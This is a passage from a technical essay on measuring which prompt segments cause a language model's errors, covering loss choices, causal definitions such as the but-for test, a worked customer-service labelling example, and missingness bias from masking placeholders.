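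Wording has a similar effect. *RLPR* (2025), which describes a method for training models on their own probabilities, found the likelihood of a whole reference answer "overly sensitive to minor variations, such as synonyms". If each of ten tokens in a reference answer has a probability of 0.9, and masking a segment lowers one token's probability to 0.01 because a synonym becomes more likely, cross-entropy rises by 4.5. That is more than twice the change when the right label caught up. The average probability per token, which *RLPR* uses instead, falls only from 0.90 to 0.81.

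For long answers, one must also choose whether to add up the token losses or average them. Adding gives long answers more weight. If a change of tone raises the loss by 0.02 per token, the total for a 200-token answer rises by 4. Averaging can hide a decisive error, because a digit that the model gives a 1% chance adds only 0.023 to the average over those 200 tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a broad class of language models. If such a model can copy an arbitrarily long sequence of bits with near certainty, there are other sequences that it copies wrongly while its average loss approaches zero.

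Zhao and colleagues' formula sums the loss over tokens, but their reported losses look like averages. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, the reference answers are full worked solutions and the loss starts at 1.974. If that were a sum, the model would have a 14% chance of reproducing a typical solution word for word, which seems too high. By the 19th round the loss had fallen to 1.796, with a prompt that asked for a detailed rationale and described the task as "a mathematical problem involving geometric shapes". That description fits only some of the problems, so part of the improvement may come from matching the style of the solutions.

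Cross-entropy also mixes up being right with being confident. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers, always gives its choice the same probability *c*, and is right in a share *a* of cases. Its average loss is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

If masking a segment raised accuracy from 70% to 80% and confidence from 0.70 to 0.99, the average cross-entropy loss would rise from 0.61 to 0.93, because each mistake made at 0.99 confidence has a loss of 4.6. The segment would then score as helpful, although the model gets more answers right without it.

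The loss is a poorer measure of error for models that reason at length before answering. Scoring the reference answer straight after the question tests a guess that the model would not normally make. Scoring a human's worked solution tests whether the model would reason in the same words. It is better to let the model write its own reasoning and then score the reference answer in place of the model's answer, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues and *GeneralThinker* (2026) do when training models. But the program must then generate text for every masked prompt, which is the main computation that PMPO saves, and the loss depends on which reasoning the model happens to write. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 after one line of reasoning and 0.001 after another, the model's chance of success is about 45%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.80, but averaging the two losses gives 3.5. Kwiatkowski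 and colleagues reduce this distortion by averaging the probabilities over up to 32 samples before taking the logarithm.

They also found that training on right-or-wrong rewards gave good success rates in mathematics but very poor perplexity, a measure calculated from cross-entropy. A model can therefore be good at a task and still give the reference answers low probabilities.

Many developers cannot calculate cross-entropy. According to Zhao and colleagues, commercial services typically report probabilities only for tokens the model generates, not for text the user supplies. Feeding in the reference answer one token at a time can get around this, but they advise against it because of the cost. With OpenAI's reasoning models, even the probabilities of generated tokens became hard to get. A user in the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the restriction to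 o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtained the probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off. Developers who run models themselves don't have this problem, and some serving software, such as vLLM, reports the probabilities of supplied text.

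### Comparing the wrong answer with the right one

The gap removes effects that the two answers share. In the table's last row, masking halves both labels' probabilities and the gap doesn't change. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced this kind of comparison for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking", and ordinary attribution methods usually pointed to the last word, "from", which only explains why a verb ending in "-ing" should follow. When Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the explanation pointed to "dog". For "barking" rather than "walking", it pointed to "stop".

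Their masking version, contrastive input erasure, can be applied to errors by taking the wrong answer *w* as the model's choice and the right answer *r* as the alternative. If *q* is the model's score for an answer and *x*<sub>¬*i*</sub> is the input without part *i*, then

$$S_i = \big[q(w \mid x) - q(w \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(r \mid x) - q(r \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

This score is the gap with the full input minus the gap with the part erased, so it has the opposite sign to an occlusion score. A positive value means the part favoured the wrong answer.

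Masking needs a separate run for each part of the prompt. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the gap between a wrong and a right token back through the network and divides it among the prompt's tokens. This method scores every token in a single backward pass, but it requires access to the model's internals and treats each part of the network as approximately linear.

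Testing this on failures from four benchmarks required pairs of tokens, each made up of a wrong token and its replacement. Four language models proposed the first token at which each response went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The replacement had to put the response back on a correct course, and the model being tested had to prefer the wrong token by a gap of more than 1, which means odds above about 2.7 to 1.

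| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a clean token pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Tan and colleagues excluded about two thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because no single replacement token met their standard. A small check suggests that this strict requirement could be loosened. When they tried other plausible replacements in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same. But they used small models, with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, and switched off extended reasoning for every benchmark except GAIA2. In a long chain of reasoning, an error may build up over several steps, with no single token to replace.

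The method can be informative where a pair exists. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smaller model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls," with a comma. The method showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had hardly counted against the comma. Giving too little weight to relevant text was the most common pattern among the failures that the method could explain. Occlusion has trouble detecting this pattern, because masking an instruction that the model nearly ignores will barely change any of the four losses.

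Tan and colleagues also checked their scores by masking the highest-ranked prompt tokens. In all 60 failures, the model stopped predicting the wrong token, after an average of 1.7 tokens were masked. They count a failure as fixed when a different token becomes the model's top prediction, even if that token is also wrong.

### Grading the text that the model writes

When an interface returns only text, a program can still get a graded loss by measuring the response's similarity to the reference answer or by asking another model to grade it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared similarity measures with the log-probability of a fixed output in summarization and question answering. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings held up best when judged by other measures. However, 88 machine-learning practitioners thought that BERTScore, a text-similarity measure,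 gave better explanations of the model's summaries, though their survey measured how convincing the explanations looked rather than how accurate they were.

A grader can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar wording, and it can score a summary or a letter, which has no exact answer to match. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) tested a model as a judge of mathematics solutions without showing it the answers. Given one right and one wrong solution, it would score the right one higher about 91% of the time. In a separate comparison of two text generators, one had the better likelihood in all eight settings, but the judge rated the other's quality higher in seven and equal in the eighth. The generator with the better likelihood often repeated sensible passages, and repetition is easy to predict.

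Grading adds a second model call to every masked run, and the grade depends on the criteria in the grading prompt. Chen and colleagues mention steps as well as results in theirs, so masking "show your working" could lower the grade even if every final answer stayed correct.

### Matching the loss to the question

Right-or-wrong loss is the natural choice for counting how many errors disappear when a segment is masked. It works with any interface and after any amount of reasoning, but with a small error set it will miss segments whose masking brings the right answer close without putting it ahead. The gap is the most direct way to study why the model chose one particular wrong label over the right one, but it requires short answers and access to the probabilities. Cross-entropy suits short reference answers in a format the model would use anyway, and it can separate segments that tie on right-or-wrong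 loss. For summaries, letters and other open-ended text, a preference loss or a grade is usually the only practical option.

An optimizer can also use one loss to choose a segment and another to decide whether to keep an edit. In the example where the right label catches up, the optimizer would use cross-entropy or the gap to select the segment for rewriting, then keep the new version only if it produced more right labels on the development set.

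## What it means for a segment to cause an error

Whichever loss it uses, an optimizer that acts on an occlusion score relies on a short argument:

1. Masking the segment removes the error.
2. So the error would not have occurred without the segment.
3. So the segment is at fault.
4. So the optimizer should edit the segment.

Chen and colleagues never state this argument, but HAPO depends on the argument because it modifies the segments with the highest attribution first. The argument works well when a prompt contains a plain falsehood. But masking can also remove an error when the masked segment is correct, and can leave the error in place when the masked segment is badly written.

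### The but-for test

If masking a segment corrects the answer, that supports a claim about what would have happened without the segment. Lawyers and philosophers have long used such claims to define causes. Under the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) trace the idea to David Hume in 1748 and describe the test as perhaps the most widely used in tort law. The best-known philosophical version is David Lewis's 1973 theory. Lewis judged statements about what would have happened by comparing possible worlds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). Roughly, A caused B if, among the worlds where A does not occur, those most like ours also lack B.

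A program can rerun the same model on the same message with one segment replaced by a placeholder, whereas a court cannot rerun events to see what would have happened without the defendant's act. If the replacement corrects the answer, we can be unusually confident that the segment was a but-for cause of the error, meaning that the error would not have occurred without it. This holds only if the placeholder has no effect of its own and the answer did not change by chance.

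Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states the test formally. He uses a causal model *M*, which is a set of variables and equations that determine their values, and a context *u*, which contains the background facts. *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both actually occur and there is some other value *x*′ such that

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi$$

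In words, setting *X* to *x*′ prevents the outcome. For a prompt, *X* is the text of one segment, *x* is its current wording and φ is the wrong answer. The definition requires only that *some* alternative text would have prevented the error, and masking is just one alternative. A segment is therefore a but-for cause if masking it corrects the answer, but it may still be one if masking doesn't, because a different replacement might have worked. This makes a score of zero much weaker evidence than a negative score.

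The test also fails in a well-known case. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so the test does not count her throw as a cause. Similarly, if two segments can each mislead the model, masking either one alone may leave the error in place, and the test would then count neither as a cause. Halpern handles the rock example by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. A program with access only to the model's final answer has no such intermediate fact to hold fixed.

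### Necessary and sufficient causes

Each masked run tests the cause of one particular error, while an occlusion score averages over many. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two averages of this kind. Let *x* mean that the segment is present and *y* that the model makes an error, with a prime for the opposite and a subscript for a condition that the experimenter imposes. The probability of necessity is

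$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

This is the probability that the error would not have occurred without the segment, given that the segment was present and the error did occur. With right-or-wrong loss, the repair rate estimates it. The probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

This is the probability that adding the segment would produce an error where the model had none without it.

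The shop's refund rule has different values for *PN* and *PS*. With the full prompt, the model mislabelled 5 of 20 messages. Masking the rule corrected 3 of these errors but made 6 correct answers wrong. The rule was necessary for 3 of the 5 errors, so its *PN* is 0.6. With the rule masked, the model labelled 12 messages correctly, and restoring the rule would make 3 of those wrong, so its *PS* is 0.25. An errors-only score reflects only the *PN*.

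Epidemiologists usually cannot observe the same person with and without an exposure, so they compare rates between groups. For the shop, the error rate is 25% with the rule and 40% without it, and under Tian and Pearl's formulas these two rates are compatible with any *PN* from 0 to 1. Running each message with and without the rule determines *PN* exactly, at least when the model's answers don't vary from run to run.

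Even a *PN* of 1 would not show that a segment is at fault. The refund rule produces an error only when a customer mentions a refund without asking for one and the model applies the rule literally. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) describes a widespread intuition that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this standard, the customer's wording and the model's literal reading of the rule are also causes. Occlusion cannot assign them a share of the error because it only changes the prompt.

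When an event has several causes, people tend to blame whatever departed from a norm. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. A court could judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but would blame the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. A stronger belt might have saved the passenger in both cases. For a prompt, the standard is what the shop wants its rules to achieve. The reference answers contain part of that standard, the right label for each message, but they don't show which rules are company policy.

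### Four errors on one prompt

Suppose the shop adds three rules to its prompt:

- **Gift cards:** "Problems with gift cards are 'delivery'." This was true when the shop posted paper cards, but the billing team now handles them.
- **Missing parcels:** "Label old missing parcels 'billing'." The shop means parcels missing for more than 30 days, for which it pays refunds.
- **Disputed charges:** "If a customer disputes charges of more than 50 euros in total, label the message 'billing'. If the total is lower, label it 'other'." This is exactly what the shop wants.

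The shop also wants any message that mentions a lawyer to get the label "other", so that a manager reads it, but nobody put this in the prompt. The model, a small and cheap one, then mislabels four messages:

| Message | Right label | Full prompt | Rule masked | Score | Right edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My gift card doesn't work." | billing | delivery | billing | −1 | Correct or delete the rule |
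| "My parcel has been missing for five weeks." | billing | delivery | delivery | 0 | Write "more than 30 days" |
| "Send my parcel or you'll hear from my lawyer." | other | delivery | No rule to mask | None | Insert a rule |
| "You charged me 19 euros each for three lamps I never ordered." | billing | other | billing | −1 | Keep the rule and help with the sum |

The whole argument holds for the gift card rule, which is false and misleads the model, so the shop should change it. But being false isn't enough reason to delete a segment, since a false statement raised accuracy in the logic puzzles that Melcer and colleagues studied.

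The rule about disputed charges gets the same score for a different reason. The model fails to multiply 19 by three, treats the charge as under 50 euros and follows the rule to the wrong label. With the rule masked, it associates "charged" with billing and gets the label right. Deleting the rule would fix this message but send every dispute about a 5-euro charge to the billing team. The shop would do better to let the model write out the sum before it answers, have ordinary software calculate the total, or use a stronger model. If the model multiplied correctly, the rule would not cause this error. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which studies whether language models can report what influenced their answers, also determines influence separately for each model, using the answers that model gives under changed conditions.

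The missing-parcel rule scores 0, the same as a segment that has no effect. Without the rule, the model files a missing parcel under "delivery", as most people would. With the rule, it still does so because it doesn't classify five weeks as old. The shop needs the rule because no model could infer its refund policy otherwise, and slightly more precise wording would correct the answer.

For the message about a lawyer, the fault is an omission, which masking can't test for because it only removes text. Masking might even point to a segment that isn't at fault. If masking the example about the broken parcel happened to make the model answer "other", that example would get a negative score. The but-for test does apply to omissions, but it requires inserting the missing text and seeing whether the error goes away.

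It is hard to know what to insert, since a prompt omits countless instructions. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a similar case in which a hospital has 100 doctors and none of them treats a certain patient. Any of them could have cured him, yet people blame only the doctor assigned to him. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by ranking situations by how normal they are. It is more normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient than for an unassigned one to step in.

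An optimizer that looks for omissions therefore needs a standard for what the prompt should contain. SAPO, the optimizer in *From Monolithic to Modular*, checks for four fixed segments and treats any missing segment as weak by default. This would catch a missing output format but not the missing rule about lawyers, because that rule belongs under "tasks", a segment that already has text. HAPO has an insertion operator, but applies it to a segment selected by its scores, so the scores influence where new text goes but not what it should contain.

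### Compared with what?

The missing-parcel rule makes no difference compared with having no rule, but it causes an error compared with a clearer rule. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a stuck front door that opens only with a solid push, and an alarm that any push sets off. A variable with two values cannot describe both effects, so they use three: no push, a normal push and a solid push. Someone who compared only no push with a normal push would conclude that pushing doesn't open the door. Similarly, masking can miss the effect of a better wording because it only compares having the rule with not having it.

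Hitchcock uses the example of a golfer who slices her shot. Slicing the ball lowers the chance of a hole-in-one compared with a square hit but raises it compared with not swinging. In his view, no alternative is objectively correct, and a causal claim is true or false only relative to a particular one. Philosophers call such claims contrastive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes several versions, including "*c* rather than *c*\* causes *e*". *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) includes contrasts in a formal definition, so that *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ causes one outcome rather than another.

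The refund rule is like the sliced shot. The model makes 5 errors in 20 messages with the rule and 8 with it masked. With a rule that covered only customers who ask for a refund, it might make 2. Suppose also that it made 7 errors with an earlier version of the rule, "Label anything about money 'billing'".

| Text in place of the current rule | Errors in 20 messages | Net effect of the current rule |
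|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Prevents 3 errors |
| Earlier wording | 7 | Prevents 2 errors |
| Better wording | 2 | Causes 3 errors |

One formula covers all three comparisons. If *p*[*k* ← *v*] is the prompt with text *v* in place of segment *k*, and *J* is the average loss, then

$$D_k(v) = J\big(p[k \leftarrow v]\big) - J(p)$$

A whole-dataset occlusion score is the special case in which *v* is the placeholder. For the refund rule, *D* is 0.15 for no text, 0.10 for the earlier wording and −0.15 for the better one. The shop can compare the rule with no text to learn whether it needs a rule there at all, and with the earlier wording to learn whether the last edit helped. The main question for an optimizer is whether a better wording exists, but it must write one before it can measure the difference.

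### Testing a replacement text

Liu and colleagues built their optimizer, aPSF, around such replacements. It uses two language models, an Architect that writes the prompt and a Worker that answers the questions. aPSF tries four rewrites of a segment on its 50 validation questions, and so measures *D* for four different texts.

According to the paper's text, aPSF accepts the best rewrite if it gains one more correct answer, but the pseudocode requires a gain greater than 1/50, which would mean two more. The program first works through each segment in turn, then the Architect chooses which one to rewrite. It runs for at most ten rounds and stops early if the Worker answers all 50 questions correctly.

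This procedure could repair all four of the shop's errors. The Architect could correct the gift card rule, write "more than 30 days", add a sentence about lawyers to an existing segment, or tell the model to work out the total first. But it would have to find the right wording. Four failed rewrites don't rule out a segment as a cause any more than a failed masking does, because a fifth might have worked.

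The Architect's choice of segment is a judgment about blame, and an example from Liu and colleagues shows how loose that judgment can be. The Architect examined 15 wrong answers to mathematics questions and attributed six of them to the segment "Solve the problem step by step." One of the six made a mistaken assumption about independence in a probability question, and another used the wrong method for a problem about rates. It is hard to see how that instruction could have caused either mistake. Both look more like the multiplication error in the shop example, which reflects a weakness in the model. aPSF rewrote the instruction anyway, which is reasonable because more detailed advice might help a weak model.

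In another example, on logical deduction, the Architect attributed 80% of the failures to mistakes in ordering five objects. It edited the segment on ordering in eight of ten rounds. Since the opening pass visits each of the prompt's three segments once, all seven later rounds must have edited that one. Accuracy on the validation questions rose from 70% to 76%, or three more correct answers out of 50. Most of the failures blamed on the segment therefore probably remained after the edits.

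Choosing the best of several rewrites by their scores on only 50 validation questions can also favor one that scored well by luck. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of versions per round from four to eight, test accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers, fell from 54.77% to 50.80%. They suspect that a larger pool is more likely to include a version that happens to suit the validation questions.

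On GSM-Hard, removing the segment on understanding the problem lowered accuracy by 2.10 percentage points, more than removing any other segment. aPSF had also selected this segment for editing most often, in 67% of rounds. Part of its value may come from those edits, but the result fits the idea that the most useful segment in a prompt can also be the one most worth rewriting. An occlusion score computed over the whole dataset would show only that the segment helps.

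*From Monolithic to Modular* mixes two kinds of comparison in one test. It starts from SAPO's finished prompts and deletes the role or the output format, but restores the tasks and the context to their wording before optimization. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over five datasets, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Segment | Change to the finished prompt | Average change in score | Change on GSM8K |
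|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Deleted | −0.029 | −0.080 |
| Tasks | Initial wording restored | −0.104 | −0.280 |
| Context | Initial wording restored | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Output format | Deleted | −0.035 | +0.021 |

The paper concludes that rewriting the tasks was the main source of improvement, and the large drop when the old wording is restored supports this. But the figures don't rank the segments by importance. The context's score of almost zero means that its new wording was hardly better than the old. Deleting the context would still leave the model with no question to answer, because in SAPO's prompts it contains the slot for the input. The figures for the role and the output format measure how much performance drops without them, not whether SAPO's rewriting improved them.

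### Whether an optimizer needs to assign blame

*Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Pearl, distinguishes retrospective questions about causes, such as whether a rule caused yesterday's wrong label, from prospective ones, such as whether changing the rule could affect future labels. The prospective question is closer to the one an optimizer needs answered.

HAPO's use of the scores is easier to defend if a score only has to direct the search to places where an edit might help, not identify the cause of an error. Suppose HAPO selected the rule about disputed charges. It could try deleting the rule, find that the model now mislabelled small disputes in the development set, and discard the edit. It could then try a version that begins "First add up the charges" and keep it if accuracy rose. The score would have led to a better prompt even though the rule was not at fault.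 Suspecting the wrong segment uses some extra model calls, and experiments would have to show how often such searches improve the prompt.

A faulty segment with a low score is a bigger problem. If HAPO chose among 20 segments by how many errors masking each one repaired, it might never try rewording the missing-parcel rule. An optimizer could reduce this risk by reserving some trials for segments that score zero, or by having a model read the failures, as aPSF does. A reader who saw "five weeks" next to a rule about "old" parcels would probably notice what was wrong.

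The defence also depends on testing each edit before the shop adopts it. A developer who treats the scores as a list of faults and deletes every segment that scores −1 would remove both the false rule about gift cards and the correct rule about charges.

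## Whether the placeholder is neutral

An occlusion score assigns the whole change in loss to the masked segment. That is correct only if masking removes the segment's information and changes nothing else. Many attribution methods assume that masking is neutral in this way, as Sridhar, Xue and Wong point out in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026). But the model reads a placeholder along with the rest of the prompt, and even deleting a segment changes the text around the gap. Loosely, the score of segment *k* with placeholder *v* is

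$$s_k(v) = I_k + b_k(v)$$

where *I<sub>k</sub>* is the effect of losing the segment's information and *b<sub>k</sub>*(*v*) is the effect of everything else that the masking changed. The masked runs give only the sum.

When a program scores only the errors, a placeholder that disrupts the model can look like a repair. Suppose a placeholder makes the shop's model answer "delivery" to every message, whichever segment it replaces. If "delivery" is the right label for three of the five errors, every segment scores −0.6, the same as the refund rule. Only a score over all 20 messages would show the damage. A placeholder that made the model choose among the three labels at random would also repair about a third of the errors.

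### Ways to mask a segment

The shop could mask its refund rule in at least six ways:

| Method | What replaces the rule | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Later segments move up, and list numbers or references to the rule may break |
| Marker | The word MASK in brackets | The prompt is shorter and visibly incomplete |
| Repeated filler | One dot or nonsense word per token | The length stays the same, but the repetition is unusual |
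| End-of-sequence tokens | The token that normally ends a text, repeated | The earlier segments may look like a separate, finished text |
| Bland text | "This part is left blank." | The grammar stays intact, but the model may read meaning into the sentence |
| Averaging | A different plausible rule in each run | Each prompt looks ordinary but contains a new instruction |

The placeholder's length matters because language models encode the position of each token. *COFT* (2026), which describes a method for making models' reasoning fairer, masks words that reveal a person's identity. The method replaces a five-token phrase, for example, with five copies of a marker, so that later tokens keep their positions. The paper rejects deletion because it alters the syntax and the pattern of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate tokens to one another.

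*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also uses a mask token, for example to replace "green" in "He is a green hand". The paper asserts that this removes the word's meaning without artefacts. That is doubtful as a general rule, because most chat models learn by predicting the next token and, unlike earlier models such as BERT, are not trained to fill in masked words.

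Training a model with a mask token doesn't make the token neutral either. Diffusion language models write by filling in mask tokens, so they see them constantly. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that adding extra masks to the input of one such model, LLaDA, lowered its performance by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the version trained to follow instructions. Adding dots instead lowered it by up to 3 and 10 points, respectively. In another diffusion model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects. These figures don't apply to chat models, because the experiment added tokens instead of replacing text and diffusion models treat masks as space to fill. But they show that a filler can be fairly harmless in one model and not in another.

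*DeltaTrace* (2026) masks tokens by replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) tested a method that does the same with whole sentences, and another, ReAGent, that has a second language model write plausible replacements. They added the words "Unrelated sentence." at several places in school mathematics problems, then checked whether each original sentence received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit for the answer. With end-of-sequence tokens, 19% to 26% of the original sentences did, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 31% for ReAGent. ReAGent did slightly better on all four models, but the figures were low for both methods, which suggests that the placeholder was not the main problem.

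Averaging goes further by trying many replacements. If *q* is a distribution of plausible texts and *D<sub>k</sub>*(*v*) is, as before, the change in loss when *v* replaces segment *k*, the averaged score is

$$\bar D_k = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\big[D_k(v)\big]$$

Averaging over plausible replacements makes sense for a missing word in a sentence, but what counts as plausible is less clear for a missing instruction. A language model asked to fill the gap between the shop's role and its example would probably write another sorting rule, possibly one about refunds. Averaging would then compare the shop's rule with typical rules instead of with no rule.

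PIZZA, an open-source attribution library from the research company Leap, lets users delete each token, replace it with one they choose, or replace it with a near neighbour (a token that the model represents similarly). A near neighbour keeps the sentence readable but may also keep much of the original meaning.

### Measuring the bias

Missingness bias is a shift in a model's answers caused by the masking itself and not by the loss of the masked information. The usual measure compares how often the model gives each answer with and without masking. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of unmasked ("clean") inputs that get answer *c*, and *q<sub>c</sub>* is the share of masked inputs that get it, the measure is

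$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose the shop's model labels 50% of messages "billing", 30% "delivery" and 20% "other", and masking changes these shares to 30%, 30% and 40%. The divergence is then about 0.12.

The measure misses changes that cancel out. If masking turns ten "billing" answers into "delivery" and ten "delivery" answers into "billing", the shares stay the same and the divergence is zero. The divergence can also rise for reasons unrelated to the choice of placeholder. The refund rule assigns messages to billing, so masking it should make that label rarer whatever the placeholder. Researchers therefore usually mask parts of the input at random, so that no particular piece of information is always missing.

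Jain, Salman and colleagues named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a study of image classifiers. They blacked out small squares of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding filters across it. As they blacked out more squares, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image masked, most of its predictions were unrelated to the picture.

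Jain and colleagues then tested how the mask colour affects explanations from LIME, a popular attribution method that masks many combinations of regions and estimates each region's influence on the prediction. They ran LIME with eight mask colours and compared the most important regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did. A developer who switched from black to grey could have got a largely different set of important regions for the same prediction.

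A vision transformer, which divides an image into tokens, mostly avoided the problem when Jain and colleagues dropped the masked tokens altogether. Each image token carries a code for its place in the picture, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. Deleting words from ordinary text shifts everything after them to an earlier position, although Jain and colleagues remark that removing words from a sentence is easy compared with removing objects from an image.

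### Masked words in medical questions

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias in a language model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions from two medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced between 0% and 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". They also tried several remedies, including one of their own called MCal. The September 2025 preprint of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives these divergences, averaged over the masking rates:

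| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced by UNKWORDS | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Words deleted instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Model retrained on masked text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Masked words hidden from the model's attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal correction | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

For example, if a model's clean answers were evenly split among four options and masking changed the shares to 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, the divergence would be about 0.18.

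Deleting words hardly helped on MedQA and made the bias worse on MedMCQA, even though deletion seems the most natural way to remove them. Hiding words from the model's attention comes closest to what worked for images, because it leaves the other words in their original positions and adds no text. It reduced the bias by 83% on one test but only 26% on the other. It also requires control over how the model runs, which users of commercial services don't have.

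MCal leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output. If *z* is the list of the model's scores for the possible answers, the corrected scores are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where *W* is a square table of weights and *b* is a list of offsets. To fit them, the program collects pairs of clean and masked inputs and adjusts the numbers until the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's own answer on the clean one as closely as possible. With four answer options there are only 20 numbers to fit, and the problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. On MedQA, this cut the divergence to about 1/170 of its original value, and on MedMCQA to about 1/21.

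These results are impressive, but the divergence measures only how often each answer appears, so a correction can restore the right proportions while individual answers remain wrong. The experiment also masked scattered words, which leaves broken sentences, whereas prompt occlusion masks a whole instruction and leaves the others intact. The bias in the table is therefore a poor guide to how large the bias would be in a prompt like the shop's.

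The bias depends strongly on how much of the input is masked, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each masking rate. This matters for ranking segments because they differ in length. If one segment takes up 40% of the prompt and another 5%, the longer one may get a larger score partly because masking it disturbs the model more.

MCal also has a drawback specific to explaining errors, because it treats the model's answer to the clean input as correct even when that answer is wrong. If masking the refund rule fixes three errors, a correction fitted on those same masked prompts will tend to bring the errors back. The preprint acknowledges that wrong clean answers can distort MCal's correction and lower accuracy. A developer could reduce this risk by fitting the correction on prompts in which only irrelevant text was masked, if masking that text causes a similar bias.

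The correction also requires the model's output scores for both clean and masked inputs. Sridhar and colleagues tried it on a few questions with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, but left services that don't provide these scores for future work.

### Out-of-distribution prompts

The usual explanation for missingness bias is that masked inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. A model has learned to respond sensibly to ordinary inputs, but its training doesn't determine how it should respond to a question full of UNKWORDS. Sridhar and colleagues cite *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) for the conclusion that explanations often reflect the effects of masking instead of the model's reasoning.

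Masking makes the model's confidence less reliable, as well as its answers. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. These errors in probability affect cross-entropy and the gap between two answers more directly than they affect right-or-wrong loss.

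Removing a whole segment of a prompt may produce a less artificial input than removing scattered words or squares of an image. If the shop deletes its refund rule, the remaining prompt has a role, an example and an output format, like many other prompts. The deletion would leave traces if the rules were numbered from 1 to 6 or if the prompt referred to "the rule above". So plain deletion is probably the least artificial choice for a self-contained instruction, even though it did poorly on the medical questions.

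### False information from the replacement

Besides looking strange, a replacement can give the model false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from the loss of the original information. They studied components inside a model, such as attention heads, rather than parts of a prompt. To measure a component's importance, researchers replace its value with another and record how much the model's loss rises. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce a state that never arose in training.

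Li and Janson compared several replacements in GPT-2-small, an early language model, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They used gradient descent to find the constant for each component that raised the loss least. Because a constant carries no information about the sentence, they argue that any additional loss from another uninformative replacement must come from spoofing.

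| Replacement for a component's value | Loss increase from the best constant, as a share of the increase from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with the name-swap scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average value | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from another sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By their account, about 89% of the typical component's apparent importance under zero replacement was spoofing. The last column compares each ranking of components with the ranking obtained by swapping the names in the sentence for others, which changes the relevant information and little else. Zero replacement, the crudest option, agreed least with the name-swapping ranking.

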